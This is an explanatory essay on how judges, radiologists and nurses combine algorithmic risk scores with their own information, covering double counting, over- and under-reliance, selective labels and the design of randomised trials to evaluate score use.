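Suppose 20% of the defendants in some court miss a hearing. The judge notices that one man missed a court date last year, and such a record is twice as common among people who go on to miss a hearing. His odds rise from 0.25 to 0.5, a probability of 33%. Then the judge sees that he has a high risk score, which is three times as common among people who go on to miss a hearing. If the score used completely separate facts, his odds would become

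0.25 × 2 × 3 = 1.5

which is a probability of 60%. But the PSA, for one, gives 2 points for a recent missed date. If the score already includes everything the judge noticed, its ratio of 3 covers all the evidence, and the right answer is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, or 43%. A judge who arrives at 60% has counted the missed date twice. The mistake is easy to make because it feels like getting a second opinion that agrees with the first.

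Double counting can also happen when the score and the judge disagree. If the man's score is low, with a ratio of one third, and already includes the missed date, his risk is about 8%. A judge who adjusts upward because the man missed court last year gets 14%.

Another possible error is to give the score too little weight. Economists describe this with exponents:

odds = starting odds × (ratio for own evidence)^b × (ratio for the score)^a

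Someone who uses both pieces of evidence in full has a and b equal to 1. If a is only 0.5, the score's ratio of 3 counts as about 1.7. The high score then leads to these estimates of the man's risk:

| | Score uses separate facts | Score includes all the judge's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 60% | 43% |
| Judge multiplies both ratios in full | 60% | 60% |
| Judge gives the score half weight | 46% | 46% |

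Giving the score half weight is a serious mistake if the judge's own information is separate from the information used to calculate the score, but nearly harmless if the two overlap. It is therefore hard to tell from a single decision whether a judge who discounts a score is being stubborn or sensible.

A second assessment can be very valuable when it draws on separate evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the doctor and the AI always flagged the same patients, the probability would stay at 6.5% after the second flag.

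Amin and colleagues also work out when a tool helps someone who always double counts. In their model, a person and a tool each estimate some quantity from a set of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the tool's clues that the person already has. The person knows how good each source is but combines them as if they had no clues in common. The person's expected squared error is then

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

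Each τ measures how precise a source of information is: τ_0 for background knowledge, τ_H for the person's clues and τ_A for the tool's. The second term is the penalty for overlap. With λ at two thirds, and τ_0 and τ_H both at 1, their formulas give these errors (lower is better):

| Precision of the tool | Person alone | Tool alone | Person with tool, double counting | Person with tool, combining correctly |
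|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (weak) | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 (as good as the person) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 1.4 (better than the person) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The weak tool makes the double counter slightly worse than having no tool. With the middle tool, the double counter does better than either the person or the tool alone. The strong tool does better alone than with the double counter, even though the person has clues that the tool lacks. Amin and colleagues prove that a tool can make a double counter worse only if the person already has more than half of the tool's clues. A person who combined the evidence correctly would do best in every row.

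By this measure, the overlap in a bail court is nearly complete, because the judge can usually see all nine facts used to calculate the PSA. The model, which assumes that people weigh their own clues perfectly, would then predict that the score is useless or harmful. But a judge may not know that a pending charge matters more for new arrests than for missed hearings, so a score can help by weighting familiar facts better. That benefit is lost if the judge then counts the same facts again.

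### Radiologists shown probabilities

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well radiologists combine an AI system's predictions with their own information. They recruited 227 radiologists through companies that read scans remotely and asked them to assess chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities for various diseases, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI gave no recommendation. It estimated the chance that a patient already had a disease, whereas most risk scores predict future events, but the problem of combining evidence is the same.

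The experiment had three versions. In the first, each radiologist worked under all four conditions in random order and never saw the same patient twice. In the second, they read the same patients under each condition, with at least two weeks between readings to make them less likely to remember their earlier answers. In the third, they assessed patients first without the AI and then with it. The second and third versions let the researchers compare the same radiologist's assessments of the same X-ray with and without the AI. Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers used the combined opinion of five senior chest radiologists as the standard.

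The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. Seeing these predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, but seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists moved their own probabilities towards the AI's, so they weren't ignoring the predictions. Confident predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy, while uncertain ones reduced it. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure and made confident radiologists less accurate.

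Extra information can't make a perfect Bayesian worse on average, because a perfect Bayesian would ignore it if it were useless. The radiologists must therefore have combined the evidence badly. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model with weights like a and b above, and found that two errors together explained the pattern best. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading, and they treated it as independent of that reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

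Double counting does more than underweighting to explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists worse. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that people who only give a prediction too little weight still gain something from it. They end up worse off only if they make another mistake, such as counting the same shadow on the X-ray twice, once in their own reading and again through the AI's prediction.

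The researchers calculated who should handle each case, given these errors and the cost of a radiologist's time. For most cases, the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. Few cases should have gone to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction, which is the arrangement hospitals usually have in mind. That arrangement would have been best for many more cases if the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, so training might change the result. "Accuracy" means agreement with senior radiologists, who could make some of the same mistakes as the participants. The AI system dates from 2019. A better system would strengthen the case for using the AI alone, but it wouldn't by itself stop radiologists from double counting.

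### Nurses shown misleading predictions

An average can hide what happens when a prediction is badly wrong. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about the patient from 1 to 10. Participants performed well if they rated their concern high for patients who later had an emergency and low for the others.

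The participants worked without AI, with a percentage for how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with notes highlighting relevant vital signs, or with both. Neither the percentage nor the notes included a recommended action. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own summary of the study, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100% would mean that participants were no more worried about the emergencies than about the other patients, and a larger fall would mean that they were more worried about the other patients. Adding the notes to the percentage made no significant difference.

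The AI did badly on some cases that nurses working without it found easy. When nurses used the AI, they followed its misleading predictions on cases they would otherwise have got right. In principle, they could have complemented the AI by relying on it for the hard cases and on themselves for the easy ones. The researchers think the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient, and don't think participants were being lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI.

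The losses were larger than the gains, but a hospital would also need to know how often each occurs. The tool would help on average if fewer than about 36% of its predictions were misleading, assuming every prediction is either as good as the best ones in the study or as bad as the worst, and using the midpoint of each range. Most tools in use are presumably wrong less often than that. The average may still be the wrong measure, since one missed emergency can matter more than several slightly better ratings.

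In the two clinical studies, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and the nurses gave it too much. Much of this difference probably comes from the choice of cases. If a tool is better than most of its users across ordinary cases, their most common mistake will be to disregard it. If researchers look separately at the cases where the tool fails badly, they will find over-reliance. Experience may matter too, since a student has less reason than a professional radiologist to trust their own reading. Experienced clinicians with a good tool seem more likely to disregard it than to rely on it too much, though over-reliance may well be more dangerous.

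### Bail judges who override the recommendation

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined real decisions by 62 professional bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, covering 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw two six-level scores, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, together with a recommendation to release or detain. The study is therefore about overriding a score that comes with a recommendation, not a score alone.

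The judges received the scores in a report that also gave the facts behind them and some facts the scores ignored, such as the defendant's address and the details of the charge. They generally decided from the report before the hearing, which usually took less than five minutes. The researchers could therefore see most of what the judges saw.

Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. Because the tool recommended detention in only about 16% of cases, harsh overrides (roughly 10 in every 100 cases) were about as common as lenient ones (roughly 9 in every 100).

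A judge may override a score because they disagree with it about who is risky, or because they want to release more people than the cut-off allows. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the score at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of the 80 miss court or get arrested. The judge is then compared with a rule that releases the 80 defendants with the lowest scores. If 11 of those would have missed court or been arrested, the judge's choices led to two extra failures. A judge who agreed with the score's ranking but was more lenient than its cut-off would have released the same 80 people as the rule and had 11 failures.

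The judge detained some of the 80 people with the lowest scores, so we can't observe whether they would have failed if released. This is the problem of selective labels. The researchers got around it by relying on cases reaching judges more or less at random within a shift, so that each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Some judges release nearly all of them. For each cut-off on the score, the researchers plotted every judge's release rate against the failure rate of the people that judge released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated failure rate of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the tool recommended releasing.

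On average, the failure rate among the people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the same share of people had been released based on the score. About 90% of the judges did worse than the score, and 69% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random.

It would be very surprising if so many judges were worse than random. Judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% failed, or about 13.2 failures for every 100 defendants. If releasing everyone would have led to 14.7 failures, the 17 who were detained would have accounted for only 1.5 of them, a failure rate of about 9%. The judges would then have detained safer people than they released. But the 14.7% is an extrapolation with a standard error of 1 point, and each point of error changes the rate for the detained by about 6 points. The 69% is therefore uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points.

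The 90% estimate is firmer. When the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the score. The result was similar when they counted only missed hearings or only violent arrests, and when they weighted each failure by its estimated cost to society. Without the random assignment of cases, though, the share of judges doing worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

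### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the score at least as often as the other judges. Both groups released about the same share of people at each level of the score and gave similar weight to the recorded facts that the tool used. Angelova and colleagues then built a model that predicted each group's decisions from those facts alone. The better judges did better than the model of their own decisions, while the other judges did worse than theirs. Private information therefore probably helped the better judges and misled the others.

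The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or an address in another state, although neither fact predicted much. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors in their reports, which did predict failures. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, even though a different judge had usually released that person. The better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all the judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants.

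Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug problems and ability to pay when deciding on money bail, and less on race. Years of experience and having a law degree made no detectable difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The "high-skill" group may include some judges who were worse than the score, because the researchers included every judge unless there was at least a 90% probability that the judge was worse. The researchers also interpret a low failure rate as a sign of good prediction, but some of the better judges' advantage may have come from lowering people's risk after release. At the same level of risk, these judges were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, which would reduce failures if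 they work. The judges may have been good at seeing who would benefit from help, a kind of private information that a risk score doesn't measure.

The evidence suggests that when judges in this court overrode the score, they mostly added error, though a minority added useful knowledge. The more common fault was giving the score too little weight, since most judges would have done better by following its ranking. The tool still influenced them, as release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the cut-off where its recommendation changed from release to detain.

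Studies give mixed evidence on whether doctors are using real expertise when they depart from treatment guidelines, which are recommendations rather than scores. Angelova and colleagues cite two examples. Abaluck and co-authors studied atrial fibrillation and found that measurable differences in benefit didn't justify most departures, and that many doctors' decisions were no better than random. Finkelstein and co-authors found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do. Doctors have strong reasons to choose well for their own families, so some departures may reflect real expertise.

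### How judges describe their use of scores

In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan 2024), 27 judges in four large American criminal courts described how they use scores. The courts used different tools, and at least some of the judges received recommendations as well as scores. The judges mostly described using scores selectively. One found them "most useful when the score is either really high or really low", because a middling score gave her little unexpected information.

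A judge whom Esthappan calls Brown looks for the facts behind a high score to see whether he agrees with it. This is a good defence against double counting, because it shows him which facts the score already includes. But he also said that the score was most useful when he was in a hurry and hadn't read the file, in which case he went straight to the number. That may be reasonable, since a judge who hasn't read the file has little other information to combine with the score.

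Another judge, Garcia, dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score came from a long criminal history. That could be a mistake if old convictions still predict new arrests. In a hearing that Esthappan watched, Garcia detained a man with a low score because he had used a gun with an extended magazine. The weapon did not affect the score. Nobody in the courtroom could know whether such a gun makes a new arrest more likely, but Garcia may have been thinking about how bad a new offence would be. In the decision rule, this would raise h, the harm from the bad outcome, and leave p0, the baseline risk, unchanged, so she could have a good reason to override the score even if she was no better at predicting new arrests.

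Some judges also cited scores to justify decisions they expected the public or a victim to dislike. A judge who cites a score in court may have reached the decision without it, so counting how often judges mention scores would be a poor way to measure how much they rely on them.

In a national survey by DeMichele and co-authors, which Esthappan cites, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial scores, and 79% said they always or often decided in line with them. Some judges apparently follow scores they disagree with. These figures are self-reported, but they are consistent with those from the mid-Atlantic city, where judges followed the recommendation in 82% of cases and the harm came from the other 18%.

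### When a score changes how much risk matters

A prediction-only score is supposed to improve the decision-maker's estimate of the risk without changing the decision-maker's values. In the decision rule, it should inform p0 and leave c/h, the ratio of cost to harm, unchanged. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether seeing a score also changes the weight people give to risk.

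The study's 2,140 participants were American lay people recruited online. About half read short profiles of real defendants, and the rest read profiles of people who had applied for home improvement loans. The instructions explained that risk was only one consideration, alongside others such as the harm detention does to defendants and the government's aim of helping people on low incomes through loans. Some participants saw a risk score from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10, with no recommendation. The scores were about as accurate as real ones, with AUCs of 0.67 for defendants and 0.69 for loans.

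The researchers needed to know how risky each person seemed to the participants, but asking someone to estimate risk before deciding would draw attention to risk. They therefore had a quarter of the participants estimate risks and the other three quarters make decisions. They used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant, with or without the score, as a measure of what the decision makers believed.

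In the bail task, the score made estimates slightly more accurate and reduced the detention rate from 44.5% to 42.1%. It also made decisions depend more strongly on perceived risk. Each extra 10 percentage points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. This change lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% and raised it by 8.7 points for one with a perceived risk of 60%.

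Black defendants had higher perceived risks on average, so they gained less from this change. The gap in detention rates between Black and white defendants grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points. Green and Chen then used simulations to separate the effect of new estimates from that of new weights. The new weights reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, which widened the gap from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

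In the loan experiment, the score reduced the average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%. In the simulations, better estimates alone would have cut rejections to 14.9% of applicants, but participants who saw the score rejected 23.1%, about the same as the 22.1% rejected without it. Green and Chen conclude that the score made people more averse to risk. When asked afterwards how much risk should matter, participants who had seen a score gave no sign of having noticed the change.

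The loan result may have a simpler explanation. The participants who estimated risks could earn a bonus for accuracy, so they had a good reason to copy the score. Those who made decisions had no such bonus and may have paid less attention to the score. If so, their own estimates never fell to 24%, and they rejected as many applicants as before because they still thought the applicants were risky. The bail result has a similar weakness. People who see the same score probably agree more about each defendant's risk, and that alone could make decisions follow the *average* estimate more closely. Green and Chen say their data rule out the related idea that the score merely made people more confident, but only estimates from the decision makers themselves would settle the matter.

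It is also unclear how far these results apply to professionals, who have routines and legal duties that online participants lack. Green and Chen cite an earlier experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. The experiment didn't measure how risky the judges thought each defendant was, so it can't show whether the assessment changed their estimates of risk or their priorities.

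## How the performance of a person using a score is measured

As the radiologists' results showed, a score can predict well without improving decisions. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a machine learning model that was usually right about which type of liver cancer a patient had, but didn't make every pathologist who used it more accurate. Pathologists did better when the model's prediction was right and worse when it was wrong.

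A change in decisions doesn't show that they improved. In the simulated sentencing experiment that Green and Chen cite, a risk assessment lowered the chance that judges would imprison an affluent defendant from 59.5% to 44.4%, and raised it for a poor defendant from 45.8% to 61.2%. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate would have stayed at about 53%, so the average alone would have hidden both changes. Because the defendants were fictional, nobody could check whether either change made the sentences better. Measuring real outcomes isn't enough by itself, because a court could prevent every new arrest before trial by jailing every defendant.

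To find out whether decisions improved, researchers need to know what would have happened without the intervention, but they often can't know this because of selective labels.

### Missing outcomes and other aims

The problem of selective labels is worst when a score is more lenient than the person. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether an algorithm could improve its decisions. If a loan officer had approved a loan that the algorithm would have refused, the company could look up whether the borrower repaid. But if the officer had refused a loan that the algorithm would have approved, the company couldn't find out whether the borrower would have repaid. Doctors who withdraw life support because they expect a comatose patient not to recover also never find out whether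 they were right.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that estimating the missing outcomes from released people with the same record fails if the judge used information that isn't in the record. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with identical records and detains the 30 who seem most dangerous, and police arrest 20% of the other 70. If the judge has good instincts, the 30 would have been arrested at a higher rate if released. Assuming 20% for them would make releasing them based on a score look safer than it is.

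*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another, with similar cases, releases 70. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, remove the 20 with the highest risk scores, and count the failures among the remaining 70, whose outcomes are all known. They can then compare that number with the failures among the stricter judge's 70. The method compares the score alone with a judge alone, and it provides no information about the 10 people the lenient judge detained.

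*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) instead assumes that experts are right about a case when they would consistently decide it the same way. This fills in some of the missing outcomes, but it also makes it impossible to discover a mistake that all the experts share. For example, if every judge in a court overestimated the risk of defendants without a telephone number, the method would treat those estimates as correct.

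Even when every outcome is known, a decision that looks like an error might be a sensible way to pursue another aim. A judge may detain a man who has threatened a witness, even though he is likely to come to court. Researchers who count only missed hearings will record that as a mistake. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) therefore say in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that researchers need to specify what the decision maker is trying to achieve before they compare a person with an algorithm. Repeating the analysis for missed hearings, new arrests and violent arrests helps, but it doesn't cover aims that no court record measures, such as keeping a parent at home.

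### Randomising who sees the score

The final version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published in 2025, uses a randomised trial to get around the missing outcomes. Ben-Michael and colleagues designed the method for Dane County, where the judge saw the PSA and its recommendation together, but it works the same way for a prediction-only score.

A computer calculates the score for every case, chance determines whether the judge sees it, and the judge then decides as usual. In Dane County, the judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. The method makes no assumptions about how the judge reaches a decision, so the comparison is valid even when the judge uses private information.

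It does assume that the score affects the outcome only through the decision. A defendant who doesn't know whether the judge saw a score should behave the same way after the same decision. The assumption would fail if the judge told a defendant about a high score and this changed how the defendant behaved. This is a bigger worry in medicine, because doctors often tell patients their risk. A patient who hears that they have an 18% risk of stroke may stop smoking whatever the doctor prescribes.

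Finally, the researchers classify each decision by Y(0), which here is whether police would arrest the defendant again after release on a signature bond:

| | Judge releases | Judge sets bail |
|---|---|---|
| Y(0) = 0: release would not lead to a new arrest | Correct release | Unnecessary bail |
| Y(0) = 1: release would lead to a new arrest | Release followed by arrest | Justified bail |

The two errors are setting bail unnecessarily (a false positive) and releasing someone who is then arrested (a false negative). Court records show how many releases were correct and how many led to an arrest. They don't show which bail decisions were unnecessary, so nobody can count the false positives or the correct bail decisions.

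### Why the difference is known when the error rates aren't

Suppose each arm of a trial has 1,000 cases. Without the score, the judge releases 700 people, and police rearrest 120 of them but not the other 580. With the score, the judge releases 690 people, and police rearrest 100 of them but not the other 590.

Let M be the number of people in each arm for whom release would not lead to a new arrest. Chance determined which cases went into which arm, so M should be the same in both, apart from random variation. Each of these M people got either a correct release or unnecessary bail. Without the score there were 580 correct releases, so there must have been M − 580 unnecessary bails. The same subtraction gives the rest of the table:

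| | Without the score | With the score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release followed by arrest | 120 | 100 | −20 |
| Correct release | 580 | 590 | +10 |
| Unnecessary bail | M − 580 | M − 590 | −10 |
| Justified bail | 880 − M | 900 − M | +20 |
| Total errors | M − 460 | M − 490 | −30 |

Nobody knows M, but it cancels out of the differences. With the score, the judge made 20 fewer releases that led to an arrest and set unnecessary bail 10 fewer times. That is 30 fewer errors in 1,000 cases, which lowers the error rate by 3 percentage points.

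The error rates themselves are unknown. M must be at least 590, because 590 people in one arm were released and not arrested, and at most 880, because police arrested 120 people in the other. The judge's error rate could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 42% without the score and from 10% to 39% with it. For any M in this range, the rate is 3 points lower with the score.

That calculation ignores random variation, which is large. With these numbers, the difference of 3 points has a standard error of about 3 points, so researchers couldn't distinguish the improvement from no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the trial would need roughly 8,000 cases in each arm, or somewhat fewer if the researchers adjusted for the recorded facts about each case. The Dane County analysis had 1,891 cases in total. It found no significant improvement but could easily have missed one of this size.

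### How the cost of each error enters

Adding up errors treats unnecessary bail as exactly as bad as a release that leads to an arrest. To allow for other views, let a release followed by arrest cost 1 and an unnecessary bail cost ℓ. The score then changes the total cost by

(change in releases followed by arrest) − ℓ × (change in correct releases)

In the example this is −20 − 10ℓ, which is negative for any positive ℓ, so the score always helps. Suppose instead that the score had made the judge stricter, with 100 releases followed by arrest and only 550 correct releases. The change would be −20 + 30ℓ, and the score would help only if ℓ were below two thirds. Ben-Michael and colleagues try values of ℓ from 0.01 to 100 and report where the data clearly favour one way of deciding.

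D'Amour shows that the same quantity can be written using two figures that researchers were already comparing, the number of releases and the number of releases that end badly:

(1 + ℓ) × (change in releases followed by arrest) − ℓ × (change in all releases)

When ℓ is 1, the original example gives 2 × (−20) − (−10), which is again −30. A randomised trial that reported only these two figures would therefore be enough to calculate the difference.

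The value of ℓ also determines which decisions count as good. Releasing someone with baseline risk p0 has an expected loss of p0, and setting bail has an expected loss of ℓ × (1 − p0), so bail is better only if p0 is above ℓ/(1 + ℓ). With ℓ at 1, the cut-off is 50%. A doctor who prescribed a cheap preventive drug to patients with a 10% risk would then be counted as wrong about nine patients in ten, even if the drug were well worth taking. An ℓ of one ninth would make 10% the right cut-off. A plain error rate, which sets ℓ at 1, is therefore a poor measure wherever an unnecessary intervention does little harm and the bad outcome is serious.

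### Why the score alone can only be bounded

The trial has no arm in which a fixed rule makes the decisions, but researchers can calculate what the rule would have decided in every case. When the rule and the judge agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their performance comes from the cases where they disagree.

Suppose that, in the arm without the score, the rule would have set bail for 200 of the 700 people whom the judge released. Police arrested 50 of those 200 but not the other 150. For these 200 people, the rule would therefore have made 150 errors, compared with the judge's 50, a net increase of 100.

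The rule would also have released 80 of the 300 people for whom the judge set bail, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The rule would have avoided 80 errors if none of them had a new arrest, and made 80 more if all of them did. Overall, it would have made between 20 and 180 more errors than the judge. The judge does better anywhere in that range, but if the range had included zero, the data wouldn't have shown which was better.

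As D'Amour explains, the width of the range is (1 + ℓ) times the number of people for whom the judge sets bail and the rule wouldn't. Here that is 2 × 80, or 160. The range is therefore narrow for rules that are stricter than the judge and wide for rules that would release many more people. This is a drawback for courts trying to reduce their jail populations and lenders trying to reach new borrowers, who mostly want to know about lenient rules.

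The second arm of the trial can narrow the range. The rule would release 580 people in each arm. Without the score, the judge released 500 of those 580, and police arrested 70 of them and left 430 alone. Suppose that with the score the judge also released 500, and police arrested 60 and left 440 alone. Since the arms are alike, at least 440 of the 580 would have no new arrest if all were released, and at least 70 would have one. That leaves 70 unknown cases instead of 80, and the top of the range falls from 180 to 160. Angelova and colleagues obtained a single figure in their study of bail judges, but only by extrapolating from the most lenient judges.

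### Credit for interventions that don't work

Judging decisions by Y(0) gives full credit for intervening on anyone who would have the bad outcome without intervention, even if the intervention doesn't prevent it. Bail counts as justified even for "hopeless" defendants, whom police would arrest either way, so a judge could score better on this measure without preventing a single arrest. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limit but focus on Y(0) because the PSA predicts how people behave on release, and because using both potential outcomes generally requires stronger assumptions.

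Hospitals can often avoid the problem by comparing the health of all the patients in each arm of a trial. A useless treatment then doesn't improve the results, and its side effects can make them worse. This wouldn't work for bail, because a judge who jailed more people would seem to do better. A weakness of comparing patients' health is that it tests the score and the treatment together. If patients whose doctors were given the score do no better, the doctors may have ignored it, misread it, or followed it but had no effective treatment to offer.

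### Habits that carry over between cases

Randomising by case also assumes that seeing the score in one case doesn't affect how the judge decides the next. Ben-Michael and colleagues made this more believable by using only first arrests, but the judge can still form habits. A judge who learns from the PSA that a pending charge is a warning sign may start to look for pending charges in cases without the PSA. The two arms would then become more alike, and the score would seem to have less effect than it does.

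*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models other ways this could happen. A judge might rely on a score more if it is available in most cases, because people like to work consistently. A judge might also rely on it less after seeing it make mistakes, or after seeing many high-risk results, because the judge is willing to detain only a limited number of people.

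A trial that randomises by case can misestimate the effect of making a score available if the judge's use of the score depends on how many cases have one. Suppose the recommendations would add 10 bail decisions per 100 cases if the judge always followed them, but the judge follows them 40% of the time when half of the cases have a score and 60% of the time when all of them do. The trial would find 4 extra bail decisions per 100 cases, while a court that adopted the score for every case would get 6. If the judge instead tired of high-risk results and followed the recommendations less often when every case had a score, the trial would overstate the effect.

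Imai and colleagues tested for carry-over in the Dane County data by checking whether the order of the cases with and without the PSA mattered, and they found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu point out that the judge saw the PSA in about half the cases whatever the order, so the test couldn't detect a habit that depends on that share. In Raji and Liu's simulations, which used the Dane County data, the estimated effect changed by up to ten times for some groups of defendants and hardly at all for others. The simulations assume that judges form such habits, so they show only how large the bias could be.

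A person's response to a score may also change over months of use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate this change into several effects. Suppose doctors get 70% of decisions right before they have ever had a score, 76% when they first see it, 72% after three months of use, and 67% if the hospital then takes it away.

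| Effect | Comparison | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against never having the score | +6 points |
| Habituation | Long use against first use | −4 points |
| Global | Long use against never having the score | +2 points |
| Skilling | Losing the score after long use against never having it | −3 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and habituation. A global effect of +2, taken alone, suggests that the score has little value. The immediate effect and habituation, taken separately, suggest that the score is useful but doctors gradually come to use it badly, which training might fix. The negative skilling effect means the doctors have become worse at deciding without help.

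Wang and Baiocchi also calculate how wrong a trial's result can be if it randomises by case and ignores such changes. In one of their models, people agree with a tool more often the more they use it. If the tool is right 80% of the time and long exposure raises agreement by 20 percentage points, a long trial that shows the tool in half the cases would understate its benefit by 6 points, enough to hide a worthwhile improvement.

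### Randomising by case, by person or by site

The best unit to randomise depends on what the researchers want to know and how many decision makers they have.

| Unit | What the trial can show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Case | How the same person decides with and without the score, when they have it only some of the time | Habits carry over between the two kinds of case |
| Decision maker | How people decide when they always have the score | People differ, so the trial needs many of them, and colleagues may influence one another |
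| Court or hospital | What happens when a whole institution adopts the score | Sites differ in their cases as well as their staff, so the trial needs many sites |

Dane County's trial involved a single judge, so randomising by case was the only option. This compared the judge with the same judge and was enough to make M equal in both arms. A trial that randomises judges makes M equal only if the judges receive similar cases. If one judge handles mostly traffic offences and another mostly assaults, M won't cancel out.

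Randomising whole sites makes sense when one person's decisions affect another's. If a score leads some doctors to send more patients to intensive care, fewer beds will be left for the patients of doctors without the score. In a trial within one hospital, that shortage would be part of the measured difference between the two groups of doctors.

Assigning each person to always or never have the score measures its global effect but can't separate the immediate effect from the habituation effect. To separate them, Wang and Baiocchi propose adding groups that start or stop using the score at different times. In their simulations of growing reliance on a tool, when habits were strong, this design needed at least about 175 decision makers to give more accurate estimates than randomising by case, and few courts have that many bail judges. When habits were weak, it needed about 3,700.

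They also reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance published between January 2023 and June 2026. They used an AI tool to find the papers and extract the data, which one of them then checked. Of the trials, 69% randomised by decision maker, 19% by decision and 4% by groups of decision makers. In every trial, people used an algorithm more than once, but only 18.6% of trials examined whether its effect changed with use or lasted after the algorithm was removed. Three quarters took place in a laboratory or used written cases.

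Without a trial, researchers can compare cases just above and just below a cut-off, or compare courts before and after they adopt a tool. Neither comparison isolates the effect of a prediction-only score well. At a cut-off, the recommendation changes while the predicted risk stays almost the same, so the comparison measures the effect of the recommendation. Courts often adopt a tool around the same time as laws, training or staff change, and those changes may also affect decisions.

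### How often people and AI do better together

Laboratory experiments avoid many of these problems because the researchers know the right answer to every question. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. All of them measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, which are all needed to test for complementarity. The paper reports differences in performance in standard deviations, so 0.5 means that average performance differed by half the typical spread between results.

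On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone, so complementarity was not the normal result. In tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, the shortfall was 0.27.

A lot depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

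| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. That would be discouraging for bail courts, because a score tends to be most attractive where judges predict poorly.

The benchmark is a rough guide for risk scores. More than 95% of the systems left the final decision to the human, as courts and hospitals do, but many suggested an answer, which is closer to a recommendation than to a prediction-only score. The results also varied widely between experiments. Part of the shortfall may be statistical, because using the higher of two noisy results as the benchmark tends to set the benchmark slightly too high.

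An update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), found the same pattern with newer systems. AI agents found and analysed 420 papers on generative AI, which yielded 1,955 comparisons. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone and 0.35 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone, so most of this research can't test for complementarity. The update excludes simple predictive models, so the 2024 figures are the closer benchmark for a tool like the PSA.

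## What happened when courts gave judges risk scores

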